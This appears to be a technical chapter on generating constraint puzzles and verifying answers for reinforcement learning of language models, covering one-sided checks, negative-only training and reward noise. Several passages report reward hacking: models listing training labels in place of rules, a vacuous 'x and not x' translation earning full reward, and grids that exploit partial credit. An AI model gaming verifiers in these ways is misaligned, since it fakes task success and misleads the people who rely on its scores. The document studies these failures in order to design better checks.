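Of the 61 defects, 43 were in the textbook statements rather than the translations. A faithful translation of a false textbook claim is still a good example for training a model to translate, but a model learning to prove theorems cannot prove it. A dataset used for both purposes therefore needs separate labels for whether a translation is faithful and whether the statement is true.

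## Constraint satisfaction: generated problems, checked solutions and problems with no solution

A program can generate any number of constraint problems, and checking a proposed solution usually takes a fraction of a second. It is harder to make the wording match the constraints and to establish whether a problem has a solution.

*SMTrap* (2026), which uses logic puzzles to make reasoning models waste computation, uses the standard definition of a constraint satisfaction problem as a triple ⟨X, D, C⟩. X is a set of variables, D gives each variable a domain of possible values, and C is a set of constraints. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain so that all the constraints hold. The solution is also a witness, because it proves that a solution exists.

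### A ring of four corners

Suppose the corners A, B, C and D form a ring, with edges A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The task is to colour them red or blue so that joined corners differ. The variables are the four corners, each domain is {red, blue}, and the constraints are

A ≠ B, B ≠ C, C ≠ D, D ≠ A

| Assignment | A | B | C | D | Broken edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | red | blue | red | blue | None |
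| Mirror image | blue | red | blue | red | None |
| Witness with D changed | red | blue | red | red | C–D and D–A |

The mirror image of the witness is also correct, but a checker that compares attempts with one stored solution would reject it. These two are the only solutions among the 16 possible assignments. Of the other 14, twelve break two edges each, and the two that use a single colour break all four.

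Adding the edge A–C leaves no solution. A and C must both differ from B, so with only two colours they have to match, but the new edge requires them to differ.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) train language models to use solvers, programs that search for a solution or show that none exists. They distinguish three kinds of question about the same constraints.

| Question | Ring | Ring with A–C added | What the label rests on |
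|---|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | Yes | No | A solver's verdict |
| Find a solution | Either of the two | None | The constraints themselves, or a verdict if the answer is "none" |
| How many solutions are there? | 2 | 0 | A complete count |

### Choosing the solution first

The easiest way to guarantee that a problem has a solution is to build the problem from one. To make a Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues take a solved grid, shuffle its rows, columns and symbols in ways that keep it valid, and blank out random cells. They also generate graphs with a Hamiltonian path, which visits every vertex exactly once. The generator puts the vertices in a random order, joins each one to the next, and adds random extra edges. Neither generator needs a solver, which is useful because finding a Hamiltonian path can take an impractical amount of computation.

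The same method works in calculus. One of their generators picks a function, differentiates it and sets the integral of the result as the problem. If it picked the function to integrate at random, the integral might not be expressible in elementary functions.

In a zebra puzzle, the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The generator in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also starts from the solution, filling in the whole table before it writes any clues.

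Every problem made like this has a solution, so training only on these problems does not teach a policy when to answer "none". The method also favours problems with many solutions. Suppose the generator is equally likely to start from any solution, and each solution fits the same number of constraint sets. A problem with ten solutions is then ten times as likely to appear as a problem with one, because the generator could have started from any of the ten.

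### Sampling the constraints first

The alternative is to sample constraints and use a solver to check whether they have a solution. The mix of labels then depends on how tight the constraints are. For example, suppose the task is to colour four corners with two colours so that joined corners differ. There are 15 ways to place four edges among the corners. Three of them form a ring, which can be coloured this way, and the other 12 form a triangle with a tail, which needs three colours. Sampling the edges at random therefore gives 80% unsolvable problems, while choosing the colouring first gives only rings.

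*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and problem generator released in May, samples constraints in this way. The generator picks parameters for a type of problem, such as the size of a graph, and a solver labels the resulting problem by whether it has a solution. Pati and colleagues don't balance the labels, and the mix varies greatly by type. Of 22 problems about large independent sets (groups of vertices with no edges between them), 21 have no solution. All 21 problems about graceful graphs, a kind of numbering puzzle, have a solution.

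Solver time limits introduce another bias. Pati and colleagues drop any problem that the solver can't settle within an hour, and Sun and Meel also discard timeouts. This removes some of the hardest problems, and probably more of the unsolvable ones than the solvable ones, because a solver can stop at the first solution it finds but must rule out every possibility before it reports that no solution exists.

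For yes-or-no questions, Sun and Meel aim for equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems. The two groups also need to look alike. Adding A–C to the ring makes it unsolvable but also gives it a fifth edge, so a model could learn to count edges instead of reasoning about colours. Replacing D–A with A–C avoids this clue because it makes the graph unsolvable but keeps the number of edges at four.

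### Guaranteeing a single solution

If the problem states that A is red, the ring has only one solution. Many puzzle builders want exactly one solution, as in a published Sudoku. The generator in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) makes 6 × 6 grid puzzles by filling a grid and then blanking one cell at a time. After each removal, a solver counts the ways to complete the grid and stops at two, since a second completion shows that the puzzle is ambiguous. In that case the generator puts the value back and tries another cell.

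A general-purpose solver can run the same test by finding one solution, adding a constraint that forbids it, and searching again. The second search finds the mirror image for the plain ring, but finds nothing when A is fixed as red. A guarantee of uniqueness therefore depends on the solver being right that no second solution exists, just as a "no solution" label depends on it being right that no solution exists at all.

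When a Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, checking a grid against the rules gives the same result as comparing it with the stored solution, as *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) notes. The check must also confirm that the grid keeps the puzzle's given cells, or one memorised grid would pass for every puzzle. The same paper uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character always tells the truth or always lies. With at most six characters, there are at most 64 possible assignments, so the generator tries them all and keeps only puzzles with exactly one consistent assignment.

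### Putting constraints into words

A model usually gets the problem in ordinary language, while the verifier works from the formal constraints, and the wording can fail to match the constraints. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of logic puzzles, uses a text template for each type of puzzle and fills in the details by program. A mistake in a template affects every puzzle of that type, but this also makes the mistake easier to notice.

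SAT-Bench, the dataset Sun and Meel use for reinforcement learning, instead has a language model turn each part of a formula into a sentence, so a mistake may affect a single problem. Suppose the formula for the unsolvable graph requires A and C to differ, but the wording requires them to match. The problem in words then has a solution, but a model that finds it gets no reward because the stored label is "no".

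Everyday wording also leaves constraints unstated. Sun and Meel give the example of a factory that packs exactly 50 widgets in boxes of 4 and 6, and ask how many ways there are to do it. With x small boxes and y large ones, the equation is

4x + 6y = 50

and the solutions are (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1), so the answer is 4. Nothing in the question mentions that x and y can't be negative. If the formal version omitted that condition, there would be infinitely many solutions.

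Sun and Meel reward the model for a correct translation as well as a correct answer. The solver Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to the original, meaning that both are true for exactly the same assignments. An equivalent formula earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. If the problem is unsolvable, any formula that is never true passes this test, because all such formulas are equivalent. A model could therefore write "x and not x" and earn the full translation reward without representing any of the problem's constraints, much as a vacuous statement in Lean allows a proof with no relevant content.

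### Checking "none"

Checking a proposed colouring of the ring takes four comparisons, whereas the claim that no solution exists covers all 16 possible assignments. With n corners and two colours, there are 2ⁿ assignments.

When a problem has no solution, there is sometimes a short certificate, which is evidence of this that a simple program can check. If two colours are not enough for a graph, the graph contains a ring with an odd number of corners, such as the triangle A–B–C, and a verifier could require the model to name one. For three colours, no known kind of certificate is always short. Some solvers can write a full proof that no solution exists, which a small independent program then checks, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs, but these proofs can be extremely long.

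*MathConstraint* does not require a certificate that a problem has no solution. Its verifier compares an answer of "none" with the solver's stored verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. One valid assignment can refute a wrong verdict of "no solution", but the verifier has to check assignments for problems labelled unsolvable instead of rejecting them automatically.

In some puzzles, the task is to decide what follows from the constraints. In the ring, "A and C have the same colour" is true in every solution, and "A and B have the same colour" is false in every solution. "A is red" is unknown because it is true in the witness and false in its mirror image. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to questions of this kind from six existing logic datasets. Its models write separate arguments for "true", "false" and "unknown", and the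 arguments for "true" and "false" each include a proof that Lean checks. An argument for "unknown" contains no proof, so part of its reward depends on the dataset's label alone.

In a problem with finitely many assignments, one solution in which the claim holds and another in which it fails would together certify the label "unknown". The label "true" is harder to support because it is another claim that no solution exists. For example, proving that A and C must match is the same as proving that the ring has no solution once the edge A–C is added.

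### MathConstraint and the gap between deciding and finding

*MathConstraint* has 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, Sudoku and scheduling. A model either gives a solution or answers that there is none. The verifier adds the values in a proposed solution to the original problem as extra constraints and runs the solver again. For the ring, it would add A = red, B = blue, C = red and D = blue. If the enlarged problem still has a solution, the values are compatible with all the constraints, so the verifier accepts them, whether they are the witness or its mirror image.

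Pati and colleagues had to bypass a filter in their software to achieve this for graphs. The filter keeps only one standard form of each graph, so it rejected valid graphs in other forms.

Of the 329 problems, 101 have no solution, so a model that always answers "none" scores 30.7%. The table below gives scores from spring 2026 for models without tools. Newer models have since scored higher.

| Model | Decided correctly whether a solution exists | Fully correct | Solvable problems: correct | Unsolvable problems: correct |
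|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 62% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8% | 58.1% | 43% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7% | 39.5% | 15% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% | 19% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9% | 8.5% | 1% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar overall scores, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved three times as many of the problems that have a solution. GPT-OSS-120B solved only 15% of those, and about 96 of its 130 correct answers were "none", for problems with no solution.

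The gap between the first two columns shows how often a model correctly decided that a solution exists but then gave an invalid one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap is 54.4 points. The model correctly judged whether a solution exists for 207 problems, but gave an invalid solution for 179 of them. If the benchmark had only yes-or-no questions, all 207 answers would count as correct, and a training set of such questions would reward the same mistakes.

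The type of problem is a strong clue to whether a solution exists. Based on the published counts, always guessing the more common answer for each type would be right for 273 of the 329 problems, or 83%. None of the twelve models that Pati and colleagues tested without tools did that well. The models did not have these counts, but a policy trained on problems with the same mix could learn them.

The scores are lower partly because the builders included only problems that at least one of six leading models failed, and four of those six are in the table. Some models also ran out of tokens before answering, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on 128 problems. Unfinished attempts count as wrong in both of the first two columns, so they lower both scores without widening the gap between them.

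When the models could write and run Python programs, including calls to solvers, their average accuracy rose by 28 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had run without extended reasoning, went from 18.5% to 70.5%. Pati and colleagues suggest that the solver made up for the missing reasoning by constructing the solutions.

An easier companion set of 266 problems includes hints, which fill in part of a known solution. The verifier enforces the hints, so they can rule out solutions that would otherwise be valid. For example, fixing A to red rules out the mirror-image solution. Only solvable problems have hints, so a hint also shows that the answer isn't "none".

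Sun and Meel discourage guessing through the reward. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs slightly more than 1. If the penalty is 1 + ε, the expected reward for a random yes-or-no guess is

½ × 1 − ½ × (1 + ε) = −ε/2

so admitting ignorance is slightly better. This works only if the two labels are about equally common. If 70% of the problems had a solution, always answering "yes" would earn 0.7 − 0.3(1 + ε), or almost 0.4 per problem.

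### The training collections and their verifiers

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 problem generators, each with its own verifier. They cover algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and constraint puzzles. Settings control a problem's difficulty, structure and surface style, such as the names it uses. The designers prefer tasks with many possible answers, partly because these are harder to guess. A random colouring of the ring is correct one time in eight, whereas a random answer to a yes-or-no question is correct half the time.

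SynLogic has 35 types of task. Liu and colleagues wrote generators for 33 of them and took the data for the other two from existing collections. The software checks that each generated problem is solvable, and each task has its own program to verify answers. A correct answer earns a reward only if the model also puts its reasoning and answer between the required tags.

*PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) encodes existing puzzles as formal specifications, then varies their values and constraints with a program to produce more than 83,000 puzzles.

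| Collection | Contents | Who wrote the generators and verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 generators | People |
| SynLogic | 35 tasks; 33,000 problems in the harder version and 16,000 in the easier one | People |
| Enigmata | 36 families of puzzles | People |
| RLVE | 400 environments | People |
| ReSyn | 418 environments, about 16,000 problems | A language model |
| PuzzleClone | Over 83,000 puzzles | People encode the seed puzzles; a program varies them |
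| Synthetic-Logic, from *SAT-RL* | 16 tasks with three kinds of question each; 1,399 problems | People write templates with a solver program for each |

Writing verifiers by hand limits how many kinds of problem a collection can have. For ReSyn, He and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topic keywords and asked for eight environments per keyword, each with a generator, a question template and a verifier. The same model then judged the code on whether the verifier worked without a stored answer, or whether the task was much easier for a program than by hand. It also checked sample questions for missing information and loopholes. Environments that failed got one revision.

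Finally, the model attempted problems at five levels of difficulty, and He and colleagues kept an environment only if success fell as difficulty rose. This filter removes any environment whose verifier rejects every answer, because the success rate is zero at all levels. It would not remove an environment whose verifier wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten at every level. And because the same model wrote, judged and attempted the problems, a consistent misunderstanding could go undetected in all three stages.

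In *AutoLogi* (2025), a collection of model-written logic puzzles, about 3% of the verification results were wrong. This gives a rough idea of the error rate for verifiers written by language models.

Established collections can contain faults too. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained on Enigmata, which had been public since 2025. They first corrected invalid problems and removed some malformed task categories, leaving 161,213 training problems in 35 families. An invalid problem can be impossible to answer correctly. For instance, if a maze has no way through and the verifier accepts only paths, every answer fails, including "no path".

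Such errors can spread because developers reuse each other's collections. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model in five domains and took its roughly 12,000 logic puzzles from SynLogic.

### Incorrect assignments and partial credit

Most incorrect assignments are a policy's own failed attempts. Builders can also create them by changing a correct assignment, as with D in the ring, but the verifier has to check the result. Changing one corner of the ring always breaks two edges, but changing all four produces the mirror image, which is also correct. For an unsolvable problem, every assignment is incorrect, so the correct answer in a preference pair has to be "none".

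The number of constraints an incorrect assignment breaks is a natural measure of how wrong it is, which a wrong final answer in mathematics lacks. After every move, the verifier in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports which rule the partial solution breaks and in which cells. The paper suggests basing rewards on these reports, for instance by giving a reward each time the number of broken rules falls. As with Lean proofs, partial credit is most useful when every attempt in a GRPO group fails.

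Zeng and colleagues give partial credit in some of their environments. For a Hamiltonian path through N vertices, let x be the number of consecutive pairs in the model's answer that an edge really joins. The reward is

(x/(N − 1))⁵

The reward is the fraction of necessary edges in the answer, raised to the fifth power so that poor attempts score little. With 11 vertices, an answer with 9 of the 10 necessary edges scores 0.59, and one with 5 scores 0.03. An answer that repeats or omits a vertex scores −0.5, and one that the verifier can't parse scores −1.

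Their rule for one counting problem is less successful. If the correct count is a and the model's answer is b, the reward is

(min(a, b)/max(a, b))¹⁰

If the correct count is 40,320, an answer of 40,319 gets a reward of 0.9998. Suppose a group of eight answers has one that is exact, four that are off by one and three with rewards near zero. The exact answer and the four near misses all get a GRPO advantage of about +0.77, so the update barely favours the correct answer over one that omits a case.

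The number of broken constraints can also be a poor guide to how far an assignment is from a solution. Changing D in the witness breaks two edges, and changing it back repairs both. The assignment A red, B blue, C blue, D red also breaks two edges but needs two changes. In a ring of 100 corners, the colours can alternate within each half but match across the two edges where the halves meet. Only those two edges are broken, but reaching a solution requires recolouring 50 corners.

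Credit for matching a stored solution can be worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise* (2026) rewards a model for the share of a 4 × 4 Sudoku's empty cells that it fills correctly, which is reasonable if every puzzle has a single solution. If the ring used this reward with the witness as its stored solution, the witness's mirror image would score 0 out of 4, while the incorrect assignment with D changed would score 3 out of 4.

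Partial credit can also train a policy not to answer "none". After A–C is added, the old witness still satisfies four of the five edges. Suppose a policy can satisfy 80% of the constraints in any problem, whether or not a solution exists, and gets a reward of 0.8 for doing so. Answering "none" gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so it has a higher expected reward only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

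Partial credit also depends on how the constraints are weighted. Some of the zebra puzzles include redundant clues, so a count of broken clues penalises the same mistake several times. In a 9 × 9 Sudoku, a model can ignore the given cells, write 1 to 9 in the top row and shift each later row by one place. All the rows and columns are then valid, so the grid satisfies 18 of the 27 rules about rows, columns and boxes. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by giving no credit to a Sudoku grid that breaks any rule.

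## Checks that can reject a solution but cannot certify it

A checker that tested only rows and columns would accept the shifted Sudoku grid, although it breaks the rule for all nine boxes. Valid rows and columns are necessary for a correct grid but not sufficient, because some incorrect grids have them too. When a check tests only a necessary condition, failing it proves that a solution is wrong, but passing it does not prove that the solution is right.

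A smaller puzzle shows how much such a check can miss. Ann, Ben and Cal live in a row of three houses, one in each. The clues are that Ann lives somewhere to the left of Ben and Cal lives in the middle. A check of format and permitted values ignores the clues and requires only that each name appear once.

| Houses 1, 2, 3 | Format and permitted values | Clues |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Cal, Ben | Pass | Both hold |
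| Ben, Cal, Ann | Pass | Ann is not to the left of Ben |
| Ann, Dan, Ben | Fail: Dan is not on the list | Not tested |

Six assignments pass this check, and five of them are wrong. If the check also tests the first clue, three pass and two are wrong. With both clues, only the correct assignment passes. Each added condition makes acceptances more reliable and still never rejects the correct assignment. (This fails when a language model judges the conditions, because its mistaken rejections add up.)

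### How reliable each verdict is

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, describe such checks by two quantities. Let r be the check's verdict and r* the true correctness of the solution, each 1 or 0. Then

q_neg = Pr(r* = 0 | r = 0)

q_pos = Pr(r* = 0 | r = 1)

The share of rejected solutions that are wrong is q_neg, and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is q_pos. A check is one-sided when q_neg is high and q_pos is too large to ignore.

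Both measurements use attempts by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B before any training. The programming problems came with a few public tests, and a fuller set determined which programs were correct. For ZebraLogic's zebra puzzles, the check covered format and permitted values but none of the clues. For OlympiadBench, each model looked for errors in its own solutions. Each cell gives the 4B model's figure first.

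| Problems | Check | Rejected solutions that were wrong | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions that the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 64.5% / 66.8% | 87.9% / 82.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 24.0% / 25.9% | 89.2% / 88.0% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 20.7% / 19.7% | 91.3% / 91.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 100% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 34.8% / 56.2% |
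| OlympiadBench | The model itself | 95.8% / 97.4% | 46.3% / 44.4% | 12.5% / 8.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design of the checks, because passing the public tests and using only permitted values are necessary for a solution to be correct. The ZebraLogic check is weaker than it needs to be, since the benchmark includes the answers. The experiment therefore simulates a task for which nobody has a full verifier.

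The share of accepted solutions that are wrong also depends on how often the policy's solutions are correct. The public tests for TACO and CodeContests catch similar shares of the 4B model's wrong programs. But the published rates imply that only about 6% of its TACO attempts were correct, compared with 25% for CodeContests, so a much larger share of the accepted programs are wrong on TACO.

The self-check on OlympiadBench rejects few solutions. Its prompt asks for a specific error that changes the answer, and tells the model to accept the solution when in doubt. The published rates imply that the 4B model, which got about half of its answers right, rejected about 13% of its wrong answers and 0.5% of its correct ones. As with judges of Lean translations, rejections become less reliable as the model improves. If 95% of answers were correct and the two rejection rates stayed the same, only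 about 55% of rejections would be right. Nie and colleagues' limit on wrong rejections for OSVerify has the same weakness, because it is a share of the valid proofs and not of the rejected ones. A check of a necessary condition does not have this problem, however good the policy becomes.

### Training only on rejected attempts

In GRPO, a well-formed ZebraLogic answer that breaks a clue earns the same reward as the correct answer. Xu and colleagues' method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), gives accepted attempts no reward and only makes rejected attempts less likely. For a rejected attempt y, the loss is

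(2/β) log(1 + exp(β d(y)))

where d(y) is the same comparison with the starting model as in DPO, and β is 0.1. The derivative with respect to log π(y|x), 2σ(β d(y)), sets the strength of the push. It is 1 while the attempt is as likely as it was under the starting model, 0.54 when d(y) has fallen to −10, and about 0.01 at −50. The loss therefore stops acting on attempts that have already become much less likely.

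NOPO then multiplies the loss by c/G, where G is the number of attempts in a group and c is the number that pass the check. The table shows the effect for groups of 16, before the loss starts to weaken.

| Rejected attempts | Weight on each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 |

A group with no surviving attempts has no effect, because lowering the probability of all 16 would not specify what should replace them. Survivors affect only the group's weight, so the method never directly rewards a wrong answer that passes the check. However, a group counts as much when all its survivors are wrong as when they are all right.

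Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO by training with the same incomplete checks and computing the final scores with full verification. The scores are pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Problems | 4B: untrained | 4B: GRPO | 4B: NOPO | 8B: untrained | 8B: GRPO | 8B: NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
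| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 42.9 |
| CodeContests | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

NOPO beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points wherever the check rejected at least a third of the wrong solutions. On OlympiadBench, where the self-check rejected so few, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 lower with the larger one. Removing the group weight lowered the 8B model's average from 52.1 to 49.4, still above GRPO's 48.3.

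Part of the ZebraLogic gain may come from better formatting. The published rates imply that about 28% of the 4B model's attempts and half of the 8B model's failed the check before training. If training only made those answers well formed, and they were then right as often as the other well-formed answers, the share of correct attempts would rise from 19% to 27% for the 4B model and from 11% to 23% for the 8B model, with no better reasoning about the clues.

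The choice of pass@16 also favours NOPO. On CodeContests, the 4B model's scores depend heavily on the number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With one attempt, GRPO is far ahead and NOPO has barely improved the model. With many attempts, NOPO solves problems that the other two don't, but someone still has to pick out the correct attempt, usually without a full verifier, because the method is meant for tasks that lack one. Public tests narrow the choice considerably on CodeContests, where 16.6% of the accepted programs were wrong after NOPO training. A format check would narrow it much less on ZebraLogic.

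In the main comparison, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, though they didn't see the answers or the hidden tests. NOPO's advantage also appears on new problems. After training on CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5 on three other programming benchmarks with NOPO and 23.3 with GRPO, compared with 23.7 before training.

### Rules that only list the examples

A policy can also learn to pass an incomplete check without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with rule induction, in which a model finds a general rule that explains labelled examples. Each task describes trains and their cars, labels the trains eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule. The verifier runs the model's rule on the same trains and compares its labels with the given ones.

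Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A model can instead write "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which produces the right labels without stating a rule. Helff and colleagues also found a disguised version, which looks like a rule but classifies a train as eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars.

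To detect both versions, they rename the trains and cars, keep the colours and other properties, and apply the model's original answer to the renamed task. The two tasks are logically identical, so a real rule must work on both.

| Answer | Original task | Renamed task (train0 → t1, train1 → t2) |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Correct labels | Correct labels |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Correct labels | Fails, because t1 gets no label |

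Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 shortcuts, 184 of them on the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 Mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. GPT-5 gave four. The GPT-4 and Ministral models, which the researchers class as not trained with RLVR, gave none.

They conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained models and increase with reasoning effort. However, they only presume that OpenAI's models were trained with RLVR, because the details of that training are unpublished. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR gave no shortcuts, although Olmo 3.1, which had longer RLVR training, gave 13. The team's larger table, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, lists many reasoning models with none, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. There, GPT-OSS-120B gave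 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high, so shortcuts do not always increase with reasoning effort.

Helff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, with the same data and settings but different verifiers. One copy was rewarded on the original tasks and the other on the renamed ones. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, but it shows that training with a verifier that tests only labels can be enough to make a model list them.

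### Checking a consequence of a solution

A correct rule produces the correct labels, but so can something other than a rule. Similarly, unsound reasoning can reach a correct final answer, and an incorrect program can produce a few correct outputs. A verifier that checks only the labels, the final answer or a few outputs is testing a consequence of a good solution, so its acceptances depend on the assumption that nothing else produces that consequence.

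The risk depends on how easily a policy can produce the consequence without a solution. In the train tasks this takes almost no effort, because the labels are in the question. A numerical answer is usually not in the question, so a model has to work it out or guess it. Gupta and Joshi note that even a deterministic checker can be gamed in this way when it tests a substitute for the intended property. The label check could be gamed even though it contained no programming error and never misreported a label.

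Renaming makes the consequence harder to fake, but surviving it is still only a necessary condition. A model could describe every eastbound train in full by its colours, lengths and other properties, and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would survive renaming but be little more than a list. Testing it on new trains, labelled by the intended rule, would reveal this.

Negative-only training with the original verifier would not penalise listing either, because that verifier never rejects a correct list. It would remove the direct reward for listing, but it would also lower the probability of every failed attempt at a real rule, and some of that probability could move to lists.

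### Where the probability goes

That possibility is an instance of a general objection to learning from rejections. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, argue that a hard problem has so many possible wrong solutions that penalising a few of them gives the model little information about the right one. They therefore train only on correct attempts. In their best-known comparison, on the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% (11 of 30 problems) with their method and 30.0% (9 of 30) with GRPO.

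Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, reply that the model already has a view about which alternatives are likely. They calculate how a penalty on one token changes the scores, called logits, from which the model computes its probabilities. If the penalised token y has probability π_y and another token v has probability π_v, the changes are proportional to

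−π_y(1 − π_y) for y, and +π_y π_v for v

so likely alternatives gain the most. Suppose a wrong next step has probability 50%. The table shows one such update, with a step size of 1, for a model that has a good idea of the right step and for one that does not.

| Next step | Good prior: before | After | Poor prior: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised wrong step | 50% | 39.6% | 50% | 39.8% |
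| Another wrong step | 0% | 0% | 39% | 48.4% |
| Right step | 40% | 49.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| Irrelevant text | 10% | 10.7% | 10% | 10.7% |

The right step gets most of the freed probability if the prior is good, but if the prior is poor, another mistake gets it and must be penalized too. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the argument from the prior more generally, but adds that errors are easier to list than correct responses. That is doubtful in mathematics, where a problem with one right answer has unlimited wrong ones.

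Zhu and colleagues' experiments support the reply for a model with a strong prior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.2% of MATH problems in one attempt before training, 75.7% after training on incorrect attempts alone, and 76.3% after GRPO. But performance declined when training on incorrect attempts alone continued for hundreds of steps, and the experiments mostly used Qwen models.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found failures with other starting models. Qwen3-8B-Base's reward fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually became garbled as probability moved to irrelevant tokens. A distilled DeepSeek model improved steadily only when it trained on both correct and incorrect attempts. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that incorrect attempts are useful for contrast but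 cannot replace correct ones.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how likely the model was to produce the penalised text. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), penalising an unlikely output moves probability mostly to the output that the model already favours, and *SPS* (2026) extends this argument to whole solutions. *R³L* (2026) describes a case with the opposite effect, where the likely outputs are wrong, correct ones are rare, and the freed probability scatters across the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties made the model more certain when applied to unlikely tokens and less certain when applied to likely ones.

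Training on correct attempts alone would avoid these problems, but only if the check's acceptances could be trusted. About three-quarters of the attempts that the ZebraLogic check accepts would be wrong. NOPO's group weight is a compromise, since it acts only where the policy already has alternatives that pass the check. Xu and colleagues still found that long training could make the policy's output increasingly random, so they stopped at 150 steps and used the last model saved before any such change. They also acknowledge that rejections alone do not determine where the removed probability should go, and suggest looking for partial evidence among the accepted attempts, for example by comparing them in pairs.

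## How wrong labels affect training

Most training methods use both the solutions a verifier accepts and those it rejects, so false positives and false negatives both affect the policy. If the errors are random, their effect depends mainly on how much more often the verifier accepts correct solutions than incorrect ones.

### The J factor

As in the previous section, r* is a solution's true correctness and r is the verifier's verdict. Write FP for the false-positive rate and FN for the false-negative rate. Assume that errors depend only on whether the solution is correct, and not on the problem, the notation or the wording. (Real answer checkers break this assumption, since they reject some notations much more often than others.) The expected rewards are then

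E[r | r* = 1] = 1 − FN

E[r | r* = 0] = FP

and the difference between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

The expected reward of any attempt is therefore FP + J r*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FP:

E[r_i − mean(r)] = J (r*_i − mean(r*))

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that labels attempts at random. With a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 14%, J is 0.84, so the expected difference in reward between correct and incorrect attempts is 84% of what it would be with a perfect verifier.

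GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors also change. Let p be the pass rate and q = FP + Jp the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show, a correct attempt's average advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by

J / √(q(1 − q))

In a simplified model of training, they find that the pass rate changes at a speed proportional to

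J p²(1 − p)² / √(q(1 − q))

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way the pass rate moves. If J is positive, the pass rate rises towards 1, and errors only slow the rise. If J is zero, the pass rate has no systematic trend, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0.

### The same verifier on hard and easy problems

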